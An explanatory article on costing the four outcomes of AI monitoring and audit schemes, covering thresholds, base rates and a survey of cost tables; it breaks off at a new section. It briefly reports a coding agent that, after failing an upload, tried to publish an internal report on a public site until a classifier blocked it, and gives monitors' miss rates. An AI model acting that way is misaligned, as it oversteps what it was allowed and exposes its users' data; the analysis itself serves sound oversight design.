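# Counting the cost of all four outcomes when evaluating AI control and audit schemes

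## The four outcomes of an oversight decision and what each can cost

An oversight scheme for an AI system checks the system's actions and responds when it flags one, for example by blocking the action, asking a person to review it or restarting the system. Companies use such schemes because they now let AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) run commands, edit files and move data with little supervision. Researchers in AI control study schemes that are meant to work even when the model pursues bad goals. In both settings, whether a scheme is worth running depends on what its decisions cost, including the correct ones.

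### One command, four outcomes

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to clear out old test data, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a database table. A monitor, which is a second language model, then scores how likely the command is to do harm. The command runs if the score is below a cutoff; otherwise, the agent waits for the engineer to decide.

The table might be a forgotten test copy, or it might hold live customer orders. The scheme might stop the command or let it run, so there are four possible outcomes. Here, "intervention" means any response that interrupts, reviews, blocks or replaces an action.

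| Outcome | What happens | What it can cost | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss (false negative) | The command runs and deletes live orders | Lost data, downtime, restoring a backup | $10,000 |
| False alarm (false positive) | The engineer reads a harmless request and approves it | Review time, interruption, an idle agent | $10 |
| Hit (true positive) | The engineer stops a harmful command | Review, investigation of the rest of the session, repairs, a delayed task | $200 |
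| Correct pass (true negative) | A harmless command runs | Computing for the check, a second or two of waiting | $0.01 |

The amounts are round numbers chosen for illustration. If the engineer's time costs $120 an hour, they correspond to five minutes for a false alarm and an hour and forty minutes for a hit.

Four such amounts in a common unit form a cost table, which the technical literature calls a cost matrix. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains how to use one to make decisions. The unit can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, but all four entries must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan showed how easily people get this wrong, using the cost table that came with a well-known set of German credit data. It assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct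 decision. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. The mistake came from reasoning that a correct decision costs nothing. In Elkan's example, a bank with one customer for each of the four outcomes loses 4, and a bank with four customers who repay their loans gains 4. The difference is 8, but the cost table puts it at 6.

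For the database command, the natural baseline is the moment before the scheme decides. The deleted orders then belong only in the miss entry, because also subtracting the avoided damage from the cost of a hit would count it twice. The hit entry covers whatever the organisation spends or gains after stopping the command.

A hit, meaning a correct detection of bad behaviour, can bring a gain. In Elkan's example of card fraud, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum, so all four outcomes have a nonzero value. Catching a coding agent misbehaving can have a similar side benefit, because it gives developers a scarce real example of bad behaviour to test the next monitor against.

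The fraud example also shows that an entry can vary from case to case, since the loss from a fraudulent payment depends on its size. The harm from missing a coding agent's harmful action varies at least as much. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded harm on a scale from 0 to 10. A reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and something like leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A single figure for a miss is therefore an average over very different events.

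### Blocking, escalation and audit

Costs also depend on what an alarm triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of detecting when an agent is about to leak information, notes that if each flag sends one call to review, the rate of flagged calls is the review workload. If a flag triggers something else, the same rate results in a different cost.

A block stops an action and need not involve a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions proposed by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. The system turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, which costs far less than the $10 above. A hit can cost nearly as little, but not always.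 In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the system asked the user what to do. The user had to deal with the question, and the report still had to be uploaded to the drive.

Escalation pauses the work and hands the decision to a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. How much work the pause delays depends on details that are easy to leave vague. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that every escalation needs a named decision owner, the evidence behind the flag, a set of available verdicts, a defined scope for the pause and an event that ends it. Scope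 matters because pausing one command may waste only a few minutes of one agent's time, whereas pausing everything holds up unrelated work over a single doubtful case.

An audit examines actions after they have run, so it cannot prevent the harm it finds. The cost of a hit therefore includes the damage done before discovery as well as the repair. Even when a block arrives in time, somebody may still have to find out what else the agent did in the session. This work is routine in computer security. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, covers response and recovery as well as detection.

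### What every check costs

Checking an action has a running cost, which the operator pays whether the outcome is a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct pass. In the example, this is the one cent in the last row, which strictly belongs in the other three rows too. Claude Code's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens, the units of text by which providers meter language models, for each action it checks. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on several plans for these tokens, which moved the cost from the user to the company.

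Correctly allowing a harmless action can also involve a delay. Anthropic lets edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier, partly to avoid slowing routine coding. Other actions go through a two-stage check. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, and a slower stage reasons about the action only if the filter flags it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and the full process blocked 0.4%. So about 8% of harmless actions were correctly allowed, but only after the slower check.

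Audits also take ongoing reviewer time, which is easier to overlook. Jarmak recommends that reviewers also sample actions the monitor did not flag, since otherwise nobody can estimate how many harmful ones got through. Reviewers spend most of that time reading actions the monitor was right to pass.

It helps to count running costs separately from the costs that an outcome causes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read a model's internal activity, subtracts a monitoring cost separately from the cost of false alarms when it calculates a monitor's net benefit. One reason to separate them is that, as Elkan pointed out, adding the same amount to all four entries never changes which decision has the lowest cost. A uniform running cost therefore doesn't affect whether to stop the database command once the monitor has scored it, though it may affect whether the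 monitor is worth having.

### How a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms

To calculate a scheme's cost from the cost of each outcome, an evaluator needs to know how often each outcome occurs. The base rate is the share of actions that are harmful before any check. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. The false share of alarms is the share of alarms that are false. The last two sound alike but can differ enormously.

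The table below uses Anthropic's published figures as an example. The original version of its classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and missed 17% of harmful actions. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Nobody knows the base rate of harmful actions, so the table uses three possible rates for 100,000 checked actions.

| Assumed base rate | Harmful actions | Hits | False alarms | False share of alarms |
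|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 400 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 400 | 98% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. In general, if the base rate is *p*, the false-alarm rate is *F* and the monitor catches a share *H* of harmful actions, the false share of alarms is (1 − *p*)*F* / [(1 − *p*)*F* + *pH*]. When *p* is small, harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones, so better detection barely lowers this share. In the middle row, a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would still raise four false alarms for every real one.

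Axelsson made this argument for computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The share of intrusions caught has much less effect on these figures. If the first detector caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the ability to detect intrusions, limits what a detector can do.

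The argument also applies to AI agents wherever harmful actions are rare. Jarmak notes that a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one action. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, applied a rate of 0.37% to the traffic of a large network and calculated about 442,000 false alarms an hour, which would occupy nearly 37,000 analysts if each handled twelve an hour. But Erbacher counted individual packets, the small units in which data travels, and acknowledged that counting whole sessions would be less problematic. An evaluator of AI agents must also choose between single actions and whole sessions, and has to use the same unit for both the rates and the costs.

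Published figures often don't distinguish the share of alarms that are false from the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that are flagged. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from monitors of AI agents were false, and called this a high "false-positive rate". Anyone who took 57.9% for the share of harmless actions flagged would plan for 57,900 reviews per 100,000 harmless actions. The figures also come from benchmark data, and a larger share of the same monitors' alarms would be false wherever harmful behaviour is rarer.

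Confusion over the term "false-alarm rate" is old. Axelsson defined it correctly and then, in the same article, used it for a share of alarms. Erbacher found security papers that defined it in several incompatible ways, some of which counted missed attacks. Meteorologists have the same trouble with storm warnings. A *Corrigendum* (2009) in *Weather and Forecasting* reported that 10 of 26 articles had used "false alarm rate" or "false alarm ratio" inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

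### Why evaluators leave correct outcomes at zero

The habit of counting only the cost of errors comes partly from statistics. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor's risks as the two errors of classical hypothesis testing, a false alarm and a missed detection. That is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it leaves out the cost of correct decisions. Cost formulas based on these two errors omit it too. For example, *The More the Better?* (2026), which compares one AI reviewer with a team of them on financial memos, computes an expected cost from misses and false alarms alone.

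*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives a full cost table for an approval gate on a coding agent. Letting through an action that should be blocked costs 50, while correctly sending it to a person costs 1. Sending a safe action to a person also costs 1. Correctly sending a person an action that merely needs approval costs 0, which is odd because the reviewer still has to read it.

Counting a correct pass as zero is often a fair approximation. Erbacher wrote that a true negative "literally has zero value", which is hard to dispute for a single network packet. But at one cent each, checking 100,000 actions costs $1,000.

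Hits can cost more in total than false alarms even when they are rarer, so their rarity, the usual reason for leaving out their cost, does not settle the matter. In the middle row of the table above, 83 hits cost $16,600 at the illustrative prices, while 400 false alarms cost only $4,000. The 17 misses cost $170,000, however, so an evaluator might reasonably ignore both smaller sums. Elkan's method combines the costs of all four outcomes into an intervention threshold, the probability of harm above which intervening costs less on average than letting the action through. Omitting a cost may move that threshold a long way or hardly at all. When does pricing correct outcomes at zero change where to set the cutoff or which scheme to run?

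## Which costs existing evaluations include

Published cost tables differ in which outcomes they assign a cost to. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection* (Lee, Miller and colleagues, 2000) has one of the oldest and most complete, with a cost formula for each outcome of a system that watches network connections for attacks. Most later evaluations are simpler. Some assign a cost only to the two errors, and others assign the same cost to every intervention, whether or not it caught anything.

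### Damage, response and running cost

Lee and colleagues divide costs into three kinds. The damage cost is the most harm an attack could do if nobody stopped it. The response cost is the cost of acting on an alarm, for example by suspending the connection, checking whether the attacker reached any data or collecting evidence for a prosecution. The operational cost is the running cost of the detector, mainly the computing needed to examine each connection. If *D* is the damage and *R* the response, the four outcomes cost:

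- Miss: *D*
- False alarm: *R* + *P*, where *P* is a penalty for disturbing a legitimate user
- Hit: *R* + *εD*, where *ε* is the share of the damage already done when the response takes effect
- Correct pass: 0

When a false alarm makes the system cut off a legitimate connection, Lee and colleagues suggest assigning it the same cost as a denial-of-service attack, since the user loses the service either way. They also include a fifth outcome, in which an alarm correctly reports an attack but names the wrong kind. Its cost is that of the response plus any damage the wrong response fails to prevent.

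The share *ε* ranges from 0 to 1. In *Cost Models*, a later version of the model from November 2000, *ε* depends on how far the attack has progressed. For an AI agent, *ε* would be 0 if a scheme blocked a command before it ran, and might be close to 1 if an audit found the damage a week later.

Lee and colleagues assign zero cost to a correct pass because they add the running cost separately for every connection. In practice they could not add the two, because they measured damage and response on one relative scale and computing on another, where a feature taken from a connection's first three packets cost 1 and a statistic covering several connections cost 100. They therefore compared the two totals separately. They also left out the cost of the staff who maintain the system.

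### When a correct alarm is not worth a response

If responding costs at least as much as the damage, the system in this model only logs the attack. A hit then costs *D*, the same as a miss, and a false alarm for that type of attack costs nothing. The table shows the values Lee and colleagues used in their experiments, where they assumed that a response prevents all the damage.

| Type of attack | Damage | Response | Cheapest reaction to a hit |
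|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining administrator access | 100 | 40 | Respond, for 40 |
| Breaking in remotely | 50 | 40 | Respond, for 40 |
| Denial of service | 20 | 20 | Either, for 20 |
| Probing, such as scanning for open ports | 2 | 20 | Ignore, for 2 |

Lee and colleagues chose the table's values to fit an existing policy. They started from the judgement that many businesses ignore probes, gave probes a damage of 2, and then picked a response cost high enough to match that judgement. The values are useful for training a detector, but they aren't evidence that responding to a probe really costs ten times the damage, or that the policy is right.

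The detector's training procedure relabelled each example with whichever label would cost least. It relabelled probes as normal traffic, so the detector had no rules for catching them. This also saved computing, because the rules for probes needed the computationally intensive statistics.

The rule needs a correction when an attack has already done some damage. Responding then costs *R* + *εD* and ignoring the attack costs *D*, so responding costs less only if *R* is less than (1 − *ε*)*D*. A remote break-in has a response cost of 40 and a damage cost of 50, so *ε* must be below 0.2. Once the attacker has done more than a fifth of the damage, responding costs more than letting the attack finish, even though the full damage cost still exceeds the response cost. Lee and colleagues tried other values for the unprevented damage, but the procedure then merged higher-cost types of attack into lower-cost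 ones, and in some cases labelled every attack as normal. They attributed this to their broad cost categories.

### One price for every intervention

A common simplification is to assign the same cost to hits and false alarms. *A Survey of Credit Card Fraud Detection Techniques* (2016) lists one such measure, in which each missed fraud costs 100 and each alarm, true or false, costs 10.

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest reasoning. When a bank flags a payment, somebody has to investigate it and contact the card holder, which takes the same work whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The paper therefore assigns the same fixed cost to correct flags and false alarms. A missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, and correctly letting a payment through costs nothing. Flagging is worthwhile when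 the probability of fraud exceeds the fixed cost divided by the amount. With a fixed cost of €10, the bank should flag a €1,000 payment if the probability is above 1%. At 10%, letting the payment through loses €100 on average, so the bank should flag it even though it is probably legitimate.

Höppner and colleagues count the phone call as a cost of a hit, whereas Elkan, in his card-fraud example, counts a gain because a refusal might prevent later fraud. A complete entry for a hit would include both.

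Assigning every alarm the same cost lets an operator calculate the total cost of alarms without knowing which were true. The overall cost is the fixed cost times the number of alarms, plus the losses from misses. A fixed cost fits less well when a hit leads to more work than a false alarm, as with the coding agent's database command.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study when a language model should ask a person for help. The model predicts what a person would decide, for instance whether to approve a loan, and then either acts on its prediction or escalates. Each escalation has the same fixed cost, for the person's labour. Acting on a wrong prediction has a higher cost, and acting on a correct one has none. The model should therefore escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds the labour cost divided by the cost of an error.

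If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should escalate when the chance of error is above 25%. Suppose the model predicts approval and learns that lenders approved 91% of similar applications. The chance of error is then 9%, so acting costs 0.36 times as much as escalating on average, and the model should act.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and measured the stated accuracy at which it escalated half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad, although nobody had given either model any costs.

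Stating the costs helped some models more than others. At a cost ratio of four, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice in 62% of cases when the prompt omitted the costs and in 64% when it included them. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 79%. With both changes, GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87%. After training on worked calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice almost every time, even on a dataset not used in training.

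The ratio of four was an assumption, so these results concern whether models can follow a cost table and provide little evidence about what the table should contain. The design also leaves out anything that happens after the escalation. It assumes that the person is always right and assigns no higher cost to finding a mistake than to confirming a correct answer.

Turan's study of an approval gate for coding agents, which also models reviewer fatigue, uses a nearly flat cost for escalation. Escalating an action costs 1, unless the action merely needs approval, in which case escalating it costs 0 and letting it through costs 5. Turan tested the gate on 125 deliberately difficult actions and found that escalating almost all of them had the lowest total cost. Under these values, escalating all 125 costs 73. If reading the 52 actions that merely needed approval also cost 1 each, the total would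 be 125.

### A moderation study that counts the benefit of a hit twice

The same question arises in content moderation, where a language model labels posts and people check some of its answers. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, smaller model to estimate whether each answer is correct, and sent the doubtful ones to human reviewers. They estimated the cost of a review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of a mistake from the future business the company would lose when customers left over undetected errors. By these estimates, a review cost about 64% as much as a mistake.

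Their labels need translating, because they use "positive" to mean that the system trusts the model's answer:

| Bachar and colleagues' label | What happens | Term used here | Cost in their formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | The system trusts a correct answer | Correct pass | 0 |
| False positive | The system trusts a wrong answer | Miss | Mistake |
| True negative | A person reviews a wrong answer | Hit | Review minus mistake |
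| False negative | A person reviews a correct answer | False alarm | Review |

When a review catches an error, Bachar and colleagues count the cost of the review but subtract the cost of the mistake it prevents, so each hit becomes a gain of 0.36 times the cost of a mistake. This subtraction would be right if they measured every outcome against a policy of always trusting the model, but then a miss would add no cost, because the mistake would have happened anyway. Their formula also includes the full cost of each miss, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Elkan found the same kind of flaw in the German credit table, where the entries did not share a baseline.

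Including the cost of reviews changes the totals substantially. One test set contained 150 wrong answers, and always trusting the model cost $127, or about 85 cents per mistake. At the ratio of 0.64, a review costs about 54 cents. For GPT-4o-mini, the study reports 148 reviews and a total cost of $38, but the reviews alone would cost about $80. The published accuracy scores imply that about 45 mistakes were missed, which adds about $38. The total is then about $118, a saving of roughly 7% over always trusting the model, compared with 70% using the published totals.

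For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the conclusion reverses. The study reports a cost of $77, well below the $127 cost of reviewing nothing. But the 227 reviews would cost about $123, and missed mistakes would bring the total to about $156, so the company would have done better to review nothing. The second model is still useful for choosing what to review. For GPT-4o-mini, the best of the simpler methods sent 331 answers to reviewers, which would cost about $179 before counting missed mistakes.

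Counting the benefit twice also makes reviews look worthwhile at too low a chance of a mistake. At a ratio of 0.64, a review is worthwhile only when that chance is above 64%, but anyone who minimised the published formula would start reviewing at 32%.

### Evaluations that price only the errors

Other evaluations assign no cost to hits. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) sets the cost of both correct outcomes to zero in its example cost table, and more recent work on security alerts often does the same.

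Howe, Morin and colleagues (2024), in *A cost-sensitive approach for managing intrusion alerts in OT environments*, studied detectors for industrial networks, such as those for power grids and factories. They estimated the cost of a false alarm at $10, based on analysts' pay and how fast they review alerts. For a 3D-printing plant, they put the cost of a successful attack at about $20,000 and assumed a 1% chance that a missed packet leads to one. Dividing the resulting $200 among three types of attack gave $67 per miss. The same method gave $2,500 per miss for an electric utility, based on a $1 million outage.

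The introduction to that study gives an example in which leaving out the cost of hits is harmless. An attack would cost $10,000 and each review costs $20. If the detector raises 200 false alarms to catch one attack, reviewing the false alarms costs $4,000 and the organisation saves $6,000. Counting the review of the real alarm would reduce the saving to $5,980.

The experiments are different, because attacks are common in the data. About 22% of the packets from the printing plant were malicious, including roughly 6,500 in Howe and colleagues' test set. Their detectors caught nearly all of these, and reviewing them at $10 each would cost about $65,000. The lowest total they report for this case is $1,098. The $65,000 figure greatly overestimates the real labour, because an analyst would not investigate every packet of one network scan separately. But the $1,098 total includes a charge for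 each false-alarm packet and nothing for investigating the scan itself. The missing amount is almost the same for all four detectors, so including it would affect a budget more than the choice between them.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, used fixed rules to simulate how analysts in a security operations centre (the team that handles an organisation's security alerts) decide which alerts to investigate. A miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. They counted no cost for a correct escalation, although it also starts an investigation. They compared a conventional cutoff of a 50% probability of attack with a cutoff of about 9%, derived from the two costs. The rule with the lower cutoff also escalated any alert about which the detector was very uncertain.

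With one of the two detectors tested, the lower cutoff reduced misses from 27,400 to 77 and raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. The total cost fell from 286,034 to 18,777. Other results for the same data imply that the lower cutoff also produced at least 32,400 hits. If each hit cost 1, as a false alarm does, the new total would be above 51,000. That is still far below the 286,034 at the conventional cutoff, so the recommendation holds, but analysts would have almost three times as much work as the false alarms alone would create.

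### Workloads and running costs without a full cost table

Some evaluations count hits as work but don't assign them a cost. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several language-model agents that decides which security alerts need a human analyst. The paper reports the system's "Investigation Load", the share of all alerts that reach an analyst, including both hits and false alarms. On 1,247 alerts the load was 18.4%, or about 230 alerts. Around 218 of these were real attacks, so a measure that counted only false alarms would include only about 12 of the 230 investigations. But attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this test, and false alarms would be a larger share of the work where attacks are rarer.

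Tsegai and colleagues also report the computing cost, which was about 11 cents per alert, or $136 for the whole test. They warn against judging a system by its workload alone, since a system that dismissed every alert would have a workload of zero and miss every attack. The simplest remedy, which they adopt, is to report the workload next to the share of attacks missed.

The same problem affects the review cost in *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a design in which a cheap screening step checks the work of several cooperating language models. Every check has a fixed screening cost, and every escalation adds the cost of a review by a larger model. Screening saves money if it costs less than the reviews it avoids. If it escalates 10% of the work, for example, it may cost up to 90% as much as a full review. Unlike most of the others, this formula counts the cost of a correct pass, but it omits the harm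 from a miss. A screen that let everything through would look cheapest, so the paper recommends judging the quality of the final work as well.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, assign a cost to all four outcomes. They consider agents that carry out business processes such as purchasing, where each case involves several decisions. Every decision the agent makes alone has a small cost, every decision it escalates has a larger one, and every mistake it makes alone adds a penalty. A correct pass therefore costs something, although the amount covers the agent's own work as well as any checking. Hits and false alarms still cost the same. Their system uses features of the situation, such as how often it appears in past records and how much money is involved, to decide whether to escalate, so it can estimate the expected number of escalations per case before deployment.

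Many evaluations report rates and leave readers to work out the costs, as Anthropic did with the two error rates of its Claude Code classifier. Research on schemes for AI that may act against its overseers usually compares the harm a scheme catches with either the usefulness it retains or a budget. One published scheme measures its budget only on benign outputs, because misbehaviour is rare.

### The cost tables compared

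In the table below, "flat" means that a hit costs the same as a false alarm.

| Evaluation | Miss | False alarm | Hit | Correct pass | Treatment of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, network attacks | Full damage | Response plus penalty for disruption | Response plus damage already done | 0, with running cost added separately | Own formula |
| Bachar and colleagues, content moderation | Cost of a mistake | Review, about 0.64 of a mistake | Review minus the mistake prevented | 0 | Review charged, benefit counted twice |
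| Höppner and colleagues, payment fraud | Amount of the payment | Fixed cost | Same fixed cost | 0 | Flat |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, delegated decisions | Cost of an error | Labour | Same labour | 0 | Flat |
| Pal and Bhattacharya, business processes | Cost of an autonomous decision plus penalty | Cost of an escalated decision | Same as a false alarm | Cost of an autonomous decision | Flat |
| *Jev-LiteMAS*, cooperating models | Screening only | Screening plus review | Same as a false alarm | Screening | Flat |
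| Turan, coding agents | 50, or 5 if the action only needed approval | 1 | 1, or 0 if the action only needed approval | 0 | Mostly flat |
| Tsegai and colleagues, security alerts | Reported as a rate | Counted in the workload | Counted in the workload | Computing only, reported separately | Counted but not priced |
| Howe and colleagues, industrial networks | $67 or $2,500 in the main scenario | $10 | 0 | 0 | Omitted |
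| Chowdhury and Tanvir, security alerts | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted |

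## How the cost of correct interventions changes thresholds, totals and rankings

An operator uses the cost table to decide how likely harm must be before the scheme intervenes, and which scheme to run, if any. The cost of a hit noticeably changes the intervention threshold only if it is a sizeable share of the cost of a miss. But even a small share can change which scheme has the lowest total cost, because the total includes the cost of every hit.

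### Deriving the intervention threshold

Let *q* be the probability that a particular action is harmful. If the scheme intervenes, the outcome is a hit with probability *q* and a false alarm otherwise, so the average cost is:

*q* × hit + (1 − *q*) × false alarm

If the scheme lets the action through, the average cost is:

*q* × miss + (1 − *q*) × correct pass

Intervening therefore costs less when:

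(1 − *q*) × (false alarm − correct pass) < *q* × (miss − hit)

The first bracketed difference is the extra cost of stopping a harmless action, and the second is the saving from stopping a harmful one. The two sides are equal at the intervention threshold:

threshold = (false alarm − correct pass) / [(false alarm − correct pass) + (miss − hit)]

For the coding agent's database command, stopping a harmless command costs $10 more than letting it run. Stopping a harmful one saves $9,800, which is the $10,000 cost of a miss minus the $200 cost of a hit. The threshold is therefore 10/9,810, or 0.102%. If hits cost nothing, it would be 10/10,010, or 0.100%. No monitor estimates probabilities precisely enough for that difference to matter.

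The threshold applies to a true probability of harm, which a monitor's score may not be. Developers often train a monitor on data with a far higher share of harmful actions than it will meet in use. Elkan derived a correction, which is simplest to apply to odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). The corrected odds are the odds from the monitor's score, multiplied by the odds of harm in real use and divided by the odds of harm in the training data. If half the training examples were harmful but only 1 in 1,000 real actions is, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 999, so the real probability of harm is about 0.9%. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless actions each look the same in use as they did in training.

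If the scores don't behave like probabilities, the operator can try many cutoffs on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that this only requires the monitor to rank actions accurately. The search still uses the cost table, so leaving out the cost of hits can also distort the choice of cutoff.

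### Cost tables that have no useful threshold

The formula works only if a false alarm costs more than a correct pass and a miss costs more than a hit. Elkan calls these the "reasonableness" conditions.

If a miss costs no more than a hit, intervening never saves anything, and the lowest-cost policy is to let every action through. The rule in *Cost Models* for ignoring low-cost attacks is an example. If instead a false alarm costs no more than a correct pass, the lowest-cost policy is to stop every action.

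Elkan left the reader to work out the case in which both conditions fail. The formula then still gives a plausible threshold between 0 and 1, but the lowest-cost policy is to intervene below it, on the actions least likely to be harmful. Most likely, someone swapped the labels in such a table.

An evaluator should check the conditions before calculating anything, because the formula still produces a number when they fail. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a correct pass 0, a miss 2 and a hit 5. The formula gives 1/(1 − 3), or −0.5. Every probability is above −0.5, so software that used this number as its threshold would stop every action, even though stopping none would have the lowest expected cost.

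### When every intervention costs the same

Suppose every intervention costs *k* whether or not the action was harmful, a miss costs *L*, and a correct pass costs nothing. The threshold is then *k*/(*k* + *L* − *k*), which simplifies to *k*/*L*. If an evaluator leaves out the cost of hits, the formula gives *k*/(*k* + *L*) instead.

| Cost of an intervention as a share of a miss (*k*/*L*) | Threshold with hits included | Threshold with hits left out |
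|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.64 | 64% | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | Never intervene | 67% |

At a ratio of 0.01, the omission is harmless. The second row uses Chowdhury and Tanvir's costs for security alerts, and charging for correct escalations would have raised their threshold only from 9.1% to 10%. The omission matters a great deal at 0.64, the ratio of review cost to mistake cost in Bachar and colleagues' moderation study. An item with a 40% chance of being a mistake would go to a reviewer at a cost of 0.64, although letting it through would cost only 0.40 on average. In the last row, a response costs twice the damage it prevents, so it is never worth making. Leaving out the cost of hits still gives a threshold of 67%, and the threshold would stay below 100% however much a response cost.

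Ratios of 0.01 and 0.64 are both plausible. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, has a low ratio. Its cost table charges $50 for a retention offer, whether or not the customer was about to leave, and 24 months of the customer's value for a missed departure. For a customer worth $50 a month, the threshold is 50/1,200, or 4.2%, and leaving out the cost of hits would lower it to 4.0%. Across all customers, the audit found that the cutoffs with the lowest cost were between 4% and 7%. For network attacks, *Cost Factors and Metrics* (2000), a companion to *Cost Models*, sets the cost of a response at 0.33 to 0.8 times the damage for everything except probes. These are rough relative scores rather than measurements, but they fall in the range where leaving out hits changes the threshold.

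### When a correct intervention only partly works

The cost of a hit also includes any harm that the intervention fails to prevent. The customer audit assumes that a $50 offer always persuades a departing customer to stay. If the offer worked only half the time, a hit would cost $50 plus half of $1,200, or $650. Making the offer to a departing customer would then save $550 on average instead of $1,150, and the threshold would double from 4.2% to 8.3%.

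This kind of cost can be large for AI agents. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic, a small language model that watches an agent and predicts whether it will fail its task. When the critic predicts failure, the system either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning. This rescues some failing runs, but it also causes failures in runs that would have succeeded.

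Their rule for when to intervene follows from the four costs. If a failed task costs 1, then a miss costs 1. If intervening rescues a share *r* of failing runs, a hit costs 1 − *r* on average. If it ruins a share *d* of runs that would have succeeded, a false alarm costs *d* on average. A correct pass costs nothing. Intervening therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability of failure is above *d*/(*r* + *d*).

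In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks with the model Qwen-3-8B, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. Setting the cost of hits to zero would mean assuming that every intervention on a failing run rescues it, and would lower the threshold to 36%. Vasudev and colleagues compared the threshold with the agent's overall failure rate to decide whether to use the critic at all. The agent failed 89% of the pilot tasks, so they predicted a small benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant result was a rise in the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

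The same critic did harm where agents usually succeeded. On a set of questions that require several steps of research, it reduced the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% at best. The agent rarely recovered after an intervention and often went wrong because of one. Poor prediction does not explain the loss, because the critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones.

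Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, reach the same conclusion about monitors that restart an agent when they predict failure. They show that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower an agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the restarted attempt succeeds. These figures would result, for example, if the agent fails half its tasks and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of both failing and successful runs. In every 100 runs, the monitor then restarts 45 failing runs and 5 successful ones. If restarts never succeed, the agent loses the 5 successes. If they succeed 80% of the time, the agent gains 36 successes from the failing runs and loses 1 of the 5, for a net gain of 35.

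Estimating how much a hit achieves takes a lot of data. Jain and Vedam analysed 130 runs of coding agents and made 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing. None met their standard for concluding that either was better. An apparent gain of 2.3 points for one model came from a single failed attempt.

### Two schemes compared

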